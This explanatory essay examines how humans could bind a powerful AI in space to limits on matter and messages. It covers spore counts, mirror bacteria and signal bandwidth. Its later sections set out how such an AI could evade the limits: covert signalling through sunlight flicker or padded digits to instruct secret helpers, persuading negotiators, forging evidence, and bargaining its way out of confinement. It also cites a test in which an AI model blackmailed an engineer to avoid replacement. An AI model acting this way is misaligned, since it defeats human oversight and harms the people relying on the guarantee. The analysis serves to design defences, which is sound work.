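"Warm enough" means above −28 °C, because no known Earth organism reproduces below that temperature. COSPAR's earlier test was liquid water, but some brines stay liquid below −40 °C and contain too little usable water for microbes. Researchers calculated that material from a spacecraft crash on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm, so a mission there can avoid the strict rules. The −28 °C threshold is based on organisms that evolved on Earth, and one designed by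 a superintelligence might reproduce at lower temperatures.

### Samples that come back

The rules for returning samples from Mars are closer to a ban. COSPAR prohibits any crash landing that could break the container. Everything that touched Mars must stay sealed or be sterilised, a requirement called breaking the chain of contact. Laboratories may release unsterilised material only after testing it for life and biological hazards. If the seal is in doubt on the way home and the crew or controllers can't sterilise the sample, the spacecraft may not return to Earth or the Moon.

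Engineers still need a number to design a seal. In 2012 an expert group at the European Science Foundation advised that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres across or larger should be below one in a million. That size is smaller than most viruses. This form of limit suits self-copying matter because it applies to a single particle instead of allowing a certain mass to escape.

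COSPAR exempts some samples from asteroids and comets. Good evidence that meteorites already bring equivalent material to Earth is enough for an exemption. This rule uses natural arrivals as a baseline only for material of the same kind, and a mass limit would not ensure that incoming material is of that kind.

### Counting spores, and what the count misses

*Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* describes the standard count:

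1. A technician rubs a damp swab over up to 25 square centimetres of the spacecraft, or a damp wipe over up to a square metre.
2. Ultrasound shakes the microbes off into sterile water.
3. The laboratory heats the sample to 80 °C for 15 minutes, which kills most microbes that are not spores.
4. It spreads the rest on nutrient jelly at 32 °C and counts the colonies visible after three days.

One colony from one swab corresponds to 400 spores per square metre, which is already over the average limit, so technicians need many swabs. *Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices* explains that technicians still swab only part of the spacecraft and estimate the rest. Even if 100 swabs produced no colonies, the true density could be as high as 12 spores per square metre, at 95% confidence and assuming that the swabs pick up every spore.

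A reading of zero is therefore common and easy to misread. In the clean rooms where engineers assembled Europe's ExoMars 2016 spacecraft, typical counts fell from around 20 colonies per square metre to none. *Microbial biodiversity assessment of the European Space Agency's ExoMars 2016 mission* describes the final count as the method's detection limit.

According to *Performance of Multiple Metagenomics Pipelines in Understanding Microbial Diversity*, the spore count also misses most kinds of microbe, including those that grow slowly, prefer the cold, cannot use oxygen or do not form spores. Dead cells and loose DNA don't grow into colonies either, although they could cause a false detection by an instrument that looks for life. *Metagenomic Methods for Addressing NASA's Planetary Protection Policy Requirements on Future Missions* concludes that spore counts alone are not enough for missions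 that look for life or return samples, and considers sequencing the DNA on the spacecraft as well. Spores were a sensible proxy for ordinary contamination, but a party that knew the test could easily choose an organism it would miss.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

On 29 September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to move from prescriptive spore rules towards modelling each mission's risk. In the order, which Cowing (2026) published in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, Isaacman says the 1-in-10,000 threshold only reflected what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s, but he keeps it as a starting point. Missions looking for life keep their existing requirements.

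COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar change the same day. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that Mars missions could either meet the spore limits or show by modelling that the chance of contamination is at most one in 10,000 over 50 years. COSPAR's governing Bureau still had to approve the change. A NASA team of outside scientists and a lawyer met in October to reassess the Mars rules and was due to report within weeks (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*).

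In 2013 the astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch went further and argued that the rules overprotect Mars. Meteorites have carried rock from Earth to Mars for billions of years, so any Earth microbe able to live there has probably arrived already. Catharine Conley and John Rummel, who had each run planetary protection at NASA, defended the rules. The main argument for the rules is that a search for life has to exclude life that came with the spacecraft, even if Earth microbes reached Mars long ago.

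Defenders can also point out that the rules are cheap. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article on the NASA directive, reports that the European Space Agency put their cost at up to about 5% of the mission total for the Rosalind Franklin rover and under 1% for a Mars orbiter. Even 5% seems a modest price for trustworthy results, though SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies* calls sterilisation costly in time and money.

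The critics are right that nobody derived one in 10,000 from how bad contamination would be. But the proposed modelling route uses the same threshold, so the number is just as arbitrary there. Modelling would also replace swab tests, which an inspector can repeat, with a probability that depends on survival rates and weather on Mars, which few people can check. It is probably better for agencies that want an honest answer, but in a guarantee it would let the bound party calculate its own compliance from inputs that humans had no way to dispute.

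### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case for any allowance is an organism that Earth's defences might not recognise. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. None exists, but some of the scientists studying the risk wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years.

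In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Kate Adamala had herself worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

On its own, a mirror bacterium would behave like an ordinary one. It would grow just as fast on nutrients that have no handedness, according to the group's technical report, as quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life*. Immune cells, however, detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and many of those receptors would not fit the mirror versions. The body also learns to make good antibodies by cutting foreign proteins into pieces and displaying them, but its enzymes cut mirror proteins poorly or not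 at all.

Outside the body, viruses limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria by using the bacteria's machinery to copy themselves, but a mirror cell's machinery could not copy a natural virus. Amoebae and other microbes that eat bacteria might also fail to recognise or digest a mirror cell. Fewer deaths mean a smaller d in the formula for extinction, so a single cell is more likely to found a lasting population. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarises the technical report's worst case, in which mirror bacteria spread worldwide, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

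Much of this is inference, since nobody has studied a mirror cell. AAI (2025), a professional association of immunologists, notes that some defences depend less on handedness, including one branch of the complement system (blood proteins that attack microbes), some antimicrobial peptides and the detection of fatty molecules. It is also unclear whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could kill mirror ones. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says the threat could turn out to be much smaller, or absent. It also notes that the geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, and later signed the warning. Most of the scientists involved began as sceptics, which makes their conclusion a little more persuasive, although experiments could still overturn parts of it.

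The main disagreement now is about where research should stop. An immunologist interviewed by Stanford (2024) said that making mirror proteins chemically poses none of these risks and could be useful, but that nobody should build a whole mirror organism. In 2025 scientists debated possible limits at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some researchers were pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) found broad agreement against creating mirror life but thought preventing it would be difficult. In November the think tank RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) to give officials a shared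 set of facts before they debate rules.

The proposed moratorium does not allow a certain number of mirror bacteria per year, because any number above zero could be enough.

### Poisons and small machines

Poisons do not multiply, so a limit on quantity can work for them, but it has to be very small. About a millionth of a gram of botulinum toxin can kill an adult who inhales it. A lethal dose for every person on Earth would weigh less than ten kilograms, which is under two millionths of a 5,000-tonne mass limit. Spreading it evenly to everyone would be impossible, but a limit on total mass still gives no protection. Each poison would need its own limit, and the drafters would have to know the poison existed.

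A tiny machine could do harm, for example by cutting a cable or poisoning one person. If it could also copy itself from materials on Earth, it would spread like a bacterium. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 how fast such machines could consume all living things. Because they would give off heat as they worked, they would have to take around 20 months to keep global warming below about 4 °C. Faster machines would be easier to notice. The machines would therefore eventually exceed a limit on heat, but only after they had consumed a good part of the biosphere.

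### A ban on entry

For self-copying matter, a ban on entry is better than any budget. The ceiling has to be zero, which makes the budget a ban anyway, and a ban is simpler to state because it needs no list of organisms and no estimate of p. American courts required substantial damage before they treated drifting particles as trespass, but by the time a new bacterium has done that much damage, it may be impossible to remove.

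But a ban on all matter would be too strict for a bound party with industry in space. If it dismantled Mercury over 31 years and one part in 10¹⁵ of the planet reached Earth as dust, that would be about 11,000 tonnes a year, more than most of the natural dust estimates given above. Even an honest party could hardly avoid breaching the ban. The guarantee could instead set a mass ceiling for sterile dust and ban everything alive, self-copying or manufactured. The bound party would then have to sterilise its waste rock, by melting or other means, before any could escape.

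Humans might want exceptions for useful deliveries such as medicines, which they could quarantine and test, as laboratories plan to do with rocks from Mars. But COSPAR warns that a universal test for biological hazards might not be credible before scientists have evidence of the kind of life involved. Testing is also a weak safeguard against a designer who knows the tests. Humans could instead ask for instructions and make the medicine themselves, although instructions can be harmful too.

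A ban on entry also does not cover organisms made on Earth. The bound party may already have machines or paid human helpers here, so the guarantee needs to forbid releasing a dangerous organism from anywhere, including a laboratory on Earth.

### Finding a breach

Humans have little hope of catching a microbe as it arrives. If all the dust that lands on Earth each year came in grains a tenth of a millimetre across, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁵ grains, or ten per square metre. The Pegasus experiment of 1965 recorded dust hits on 194.5 square metres of panels in orbit, or one part in 2.6 trillion of Earth's surface area.

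The heat of entry would not reliably sterilise the grains either. *Simulations of micrometeoroid interactions with the Earth atmosphere* (2013) reports that up to 78% of recovered grains between 25 and 50 micrometres across had never melted. Many of these unmelted grains still got hot enough to kill ordinary bacteria, but a bound party could make its grains enter slowly.

Clean snow from Greenland and Antarctica is the best place to look for foreign grains, because little else falls there. A manufactured grain would prove a breach, but finding one would take luck unless the party bound by the limit had sent a great many.

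The alternative is to look for organisms that have already multiplied. In 2021 a group led by researchers at MIT proposed a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would regularly sequence the genetic material in places such as sewers and rivers and look for sequences that were becoming exponentially more common. This would not require knowing the organism beforehand. If scientists read a billion DNA fragments from a sample and need 100 from the new organism to be sure of it, they will detect it once it supplies one fragment in ten million. Reading ten times as many fragments would reveal it only 3.3 doublings earlier.

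Most microbes have never been described, so an unfamiliar sequence is weak evidence by itself. Humans would need a baseline of frozen soil, seawater and sewage from before the guarantee, stored in several countries like the tanks of clean air. An organism absent from the old samples but common in new ones would deserve an investigation. Scientists could look for signs of design in its genome, but they might still be unable to tell an AI's work from a human laboratory's.

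Standard sequencing would miss mirror bacteria because its enzymes work only on DNA of natural handedness. Chemists could instead search for proteins made of right-handed amino acids. Ordinary bacteria have a few of these amino acids in their cell walls, so a trace of them would not prove that a sample held mirror bacteria. Whole proteins made of them would show that somebody had built the organism.

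All these methods find the organism late. The oceans contain about 10²⁹ bacteria and similar cells. If a new kind spread evenly through them and scientists first noticed it when it made up one in ten million cells, there would already be 10²² of its cells, weighing around 10,000 tonnes. If scientists knew where it first landed, they could find it much sooner by sampling nearby.

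## Messages: harm carried by almost no energy

A ban on living matter would keep a mirror bacterium away from Earth, but it would not stop a file explaining how to make one. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits to record, and the genome of the common gut bacterium *E. coli* comes to about 9 million bits, which is smaller than many phone photos. People who built an organism from such a file would use their own chemicals and laboratories, so only a radio signal would have crossed the border.

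### The least energy per bit

In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how fast a noisy channel can carry information. If a signal of power P arrives across a band of frequencies B wide, and the noise has temperature T, the greatest rate in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + P / kTB)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Widening the band raises the rate, but never above P / (kT ln 2). Dividing the power by that rate gives the least energy per bit, kT ln 2, a limit that *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* also gives for thermal noise. For a very good radio receiver with a noise temperature of 20 K, it is

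1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 20 × 0.693 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²² joules

*SETI* (2011) gives the Arecibo telescope's noise temperature as 32 K, which raises the minimum energy needed to receive one bit to 3.1 × 10⁻²² joules. Practical systems need somewhat more.

A trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, therefore need only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules at the receiver. Sunlight delivers that much energy to a square metre in about a seventh of a trillionth of a second. The sender would use more because its beam would be wider than the dish. But even a beam that covered the whole Earth and was strong enough for any one-square-metre dish would carry only about 24,000 joules, less than half the energy in a phone battery. The radio limits on satellites would not prevent such a message either, since a signal below the lowest limit could deliver a trillion bits to a 60 cm dish in a few hours.

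### Flicker in permitted sunlight

A sender could also encode a message in the sunlight that a guarantee requires it to let through. Above the atmosphere, a detector of one square metre collects about 6 × 10²¹ photons a second, or 6 × 10¹⁵ in a microsecond. That microsecond count varies randomly by about its square root, 8 × 10⁷. Dimming the Sun by one part in a million for a microsecond would remove 6 × 10⁹ photons, about 80 times the random variation. If a dip stood for a one and no dip for a zero, the detector could receive a million bits a second, or a trillion in 12 days.

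Shutters totalling about 150 square kilometres, placed 1.5 million kilometres towards the Sun, could produce these dips. The average loss of sunlight would be half a part in a million, 2,000 times less than a 0.1% floor allows. A separate limit on flicker would only slow the message. If that limit held the dips to one part in 100 million, the detector could still read about 10,000 bits a second.

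Only people who knew to look for the flicker would receive the message, however, so it could be used to instruct a few helpers in secret but not to sway a whole population.

### Carrigan's proposal to screen signals

The search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, known as SETI, has led astronomers to debate how to handle a message from an unknown and more capable sender. In 2006 Robert Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab in Illinois, asked whether such signals need decontaminating. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes his main point, that sending data takes few resources and a message can easily be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent. He estimated that an education through graduate school would fit in 1 to 10 gigabytes. He wanted researchers to understand a sender's motives before reading much of its message.

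Carrigan was especially worried about computer viruses. Sample (2005) reported in *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker* that SETI projects were sending the raw signals they received to computers all over the world. The usual reply was that aliens could not know how human computers work. Carrigan's earlier paper, *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), called this supposed protection an "impenetrable firewall" and suggested ways to test it. Leech defended the usual reply in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, arguing that a sender that had never seen human machines and got no feedback would have to guess so many details that it had practically no chance of infecting one.

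Leech's argument is convincing for aliens but fails for a bound party, because that party would know human computers in detail and could watch how they responded.

A sender can also persuade people to run its program instead of breaking into their computers. Hans Moravec, an early proponent of reserving Earth for humans, described this danger in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Turchin's retelling in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, people download an artificial intelligence that promises them new opportunities. It makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses their planet's resources to send copies to other worlds.

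### Hippke and Learned's argument

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper. Only its meaning can then do harm.
2. A long message full of diagrams and equations needs a computer. If the sender has compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it are code, so the computer will run something the sender wrote.
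3. Researchers therefore have to isolate the computer. Hippke and Learned imagine building it on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it.
4. Suppose the program turns out to be an AI that answers questions. Running it is pointless unless people talk to it, and then it can bargain. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or offer a guard a cure for a dying daughter.
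5. The staff go home at night, and secrets leak. A public movement might demand the AI's release.
6. If the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will eventually get out.

People must therefore either destroy a complex message or accept some risk. Hippke and Learned think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, so they strongly encourage people to read whatever arrives.

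The last step is weaker than it looks. If the chance of escape is 1% each year, the total chance is 63% after a century but less than 10% after ten years, so researchers could limit the risk by ending the experiment early. If the yearly chance started at 1% and better precautions halved it every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

The second step is also avoidable, since people could write their own unpacking program or refuse everything except plain text and simple images. Hippke and Learned recommend those formats for messages that humans send. These precautions would remove most of the risk from hostile code but none of the risk from what the message means.

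The fourth step is the hardest to answer because it depends on people rather than computers. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) compares it with a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

In *Malware from Space* (Schneier on Security, 2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the paper's abstract and adds, "I think we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs." This is a reasonable reply to a worry about aliens, but under the guarantee the sender of the message is an AI.

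### Destroying a message unread

Hippke and Learned admit that destroying a message works only if it arrives once and in one place. If it repeats, anyone with a suitable receiver can record it.

Such a receiver would be cheap. In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) address a different fear, that one government might monopolise contact with aliens. They point out that searching for a signal takes a large, versatile telescope, but receiving a known one takes only a receiver for one frequency and a dish that can follow one point in the sky, at a cost of tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Listening would also look like ordinary radio astronomy or satellite communication, so a government could hardly ban it without shutting down both.

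Suppose 1,000 groups could listen and each had a 99.5% chance of obeying an order not to. The chance that all of them obeyed would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

Many people would want to listen to an alien message. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes how scientists and members of the public worked together to decode a pretend one, just for the challenge. Researchers' own rules also favour openness. In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) adopted principles under which scientists should report a confirmed detection fully to the public and the United Nations, and send no reply before international consultations. A draft of these principles in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to store the data in at least two places and make it available to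 other scientists.

The sender is a party to the guarantee, so it can promise not to send messages, which is far easier to arrange than getting everyone on Earth not to listen. But if it broke that promise, it would be more dangerous than a distant civilisation. A machine near the Moon could answer in under three seconds and adjust its messages to how people reacted, while a reply from even the nearest star would take more than eight years.

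### What a message could do

Hostile code is probably the easiest harm to avoid. Persuasion is harder to avoid, and it threatens the guarantee directly. If humans can agree to change the guarantee's terms, a party bound by it could talk them into giving up their sunlight without breaching it.

False evidence could have a similar effect. A bound party might dim the Sun and then convince astronomers that their radiometers were faulty, or it might show one country forged proof that another was about to attack.

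A third danger is a design that works as promised but also does harm, such as a medicine whose manufacture releases a harmful organism. Dependence on advice is a slower danger and can arise without deception. If hospitals and power grids ran for thirty years on advice from space, few people might remember how to run them without it, and the bound party could get almost anything by threatening to stop providing it.

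### Measured effects of AI persuasion

Persuasion is the only one of these that researchers have measured on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved its users' ratings about 12 points further than those of the control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

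Giving the models personal details about the participant added less than one point of persuasion. Checkable claims mattered more, and each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Models can also persuade people better than expert humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still led by 4.1 points. But its replies were normally 294 words long and almost instant. When the researchers limited its replies to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the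 coached debaters disappeared.

People also act on these conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds differed from those that won the most signatures, and supplying information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

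All these participants were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and secretly told some chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. The hidden campaign was weak largely because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people targeted never saw it mentioned.

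Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. That reason applies less to a superintelligence in space, since nearly everyone would want to hear it and human negotiators would have to listen. None of these experiments tested a system much more capable than people, or a decision as serious as giving up part of a guarantee.

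### Foreign broadcasts and jamming

Governments have already tried to limit messages from abroad. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations for much of the Cold War by transmitting noise on their frequencies, but many people outside the big cities could still hear the broadcasts.

Jamming would be even less effective against a bound party with plenty of power. The minimum energy per bit is proportional to the noise temperature, so a jammer that made the noise a million times stronger would raise the minimum energy for sending a trillion bits to only 0.0002 joules. The jammer would also drown out human radio on the same frequencies.

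In the 1970s governments began to argue about satellites that could broadcast television directly into homes in other countries. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) require a state that plans such a service to notify the receiving states, consult any that ask, and start only on the basis of agreements. Signals that unavoidably spill over a border are exempt and fall only under the technical radio rules. The dispute was between national sovereignty and everyone's right to seek and receive information, and the *Principles* say that broadcasting should respect both.

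The UN's space office, UNOOSA, records the vote as 107 to 13, with 13 abstentions. Western states were among the opponents, according to *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984). The principles were not binding, and twelve years later Castro Villalobos called them completely inoperative in *The DBS Declaration of 1982* (1994). That article concerns TV Martí, a station the United States began beaming at Cuba in 1990, which Cuba jammed.

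A rule requiring the receiver's consent did little when powerful senders had never accepted it. A party bound by the rule would at least have agreed to it, but humans would still have to decide who could consent for them. For example, a government might refuse medical advice that its citizens badly wanted.

### A cap, a public channel or a ban

A cap on bandwidth is the closest equivalent to a flux budget. The table shows how much data would arrive in a year under different caps, and the first two comparisons use Carrigan's estimates.

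| Cap (bits per second) | Received in a year | About as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 390 gigabytes | Two-fifths of a lifetime of images, stored once a minute |
| 1,000 | 3.9 gigabytes | An education through graduate school |
| 1 | 3.9 megabytes | Three bacterial genomes |
| 0.01 | 39 kilobytes | Five coronavirus genomes |

Even the lowest cap would let dangerous designs through, because a poison's chemical structure, like a drug's, usually fits in about a hundred characters.

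A cap would work better against persuasion. The slowed AI, which only tied with coached debaters, sent about 27 bits a second of plain text, so a cap of 1,000 bits a second would allow fewer than 40 such conversations at once. That would protect the public but not a group as small as a cabinet, and the slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points. The cap might also do little to stop the AI from getting people to act, since information mattered less for that.

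The second option is a single public channel, on which everyone sees each message at the same time. Human experts and rival AI systems could check each message's claims, and the bound party could not tell different governments different things. Limiting the channel to fixed statements would also make the messages less persuasive. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, so removing the conversation would cut the effect by about a third. But a public channel would deliver any dangerous design to everyone. A panel could screen messages before publication, but its members would be in the same position as the guards on the Moon.

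A ban on contact is the simplest rule to write, but it would be hard to enforce because a message can reach people through human helpers and leave no physical trace of its origin. A ban would also do great harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if medicines from the bound party could prevent one death in a hundred, a ban would result in 600,000 avoidable deaths a year. Humans would get no warning of an approaching asteroid that only the bound party had seen. They also could not receive its plans for solar collectors, agree with it on new baselines or settle disputes with it, so a complete ban would undermine the rest of the guarantee.

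Drafters could treat these kinds of message differently. A warning about an asteroid needs only a date and six numbers describing its orbit, which astronomers can check with their own telescopes. The sender should round the numbers so it cannot hide a message in the extra digits. Medicines made from the bound party's instructions would still need testing, and a slow enough poison might pass any trial.

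Talks about the guarantee are the hardest to make safe because their purpose is to change minds. Negotiators could insist on short written messages, with long pauses between them. Any change to the terms could also require a delay of several years and a second vote by people who took no part in the talks. Most of the measured effect of an AI conversation fades within a month, so a delay might protect humans better than any limit on the signal.
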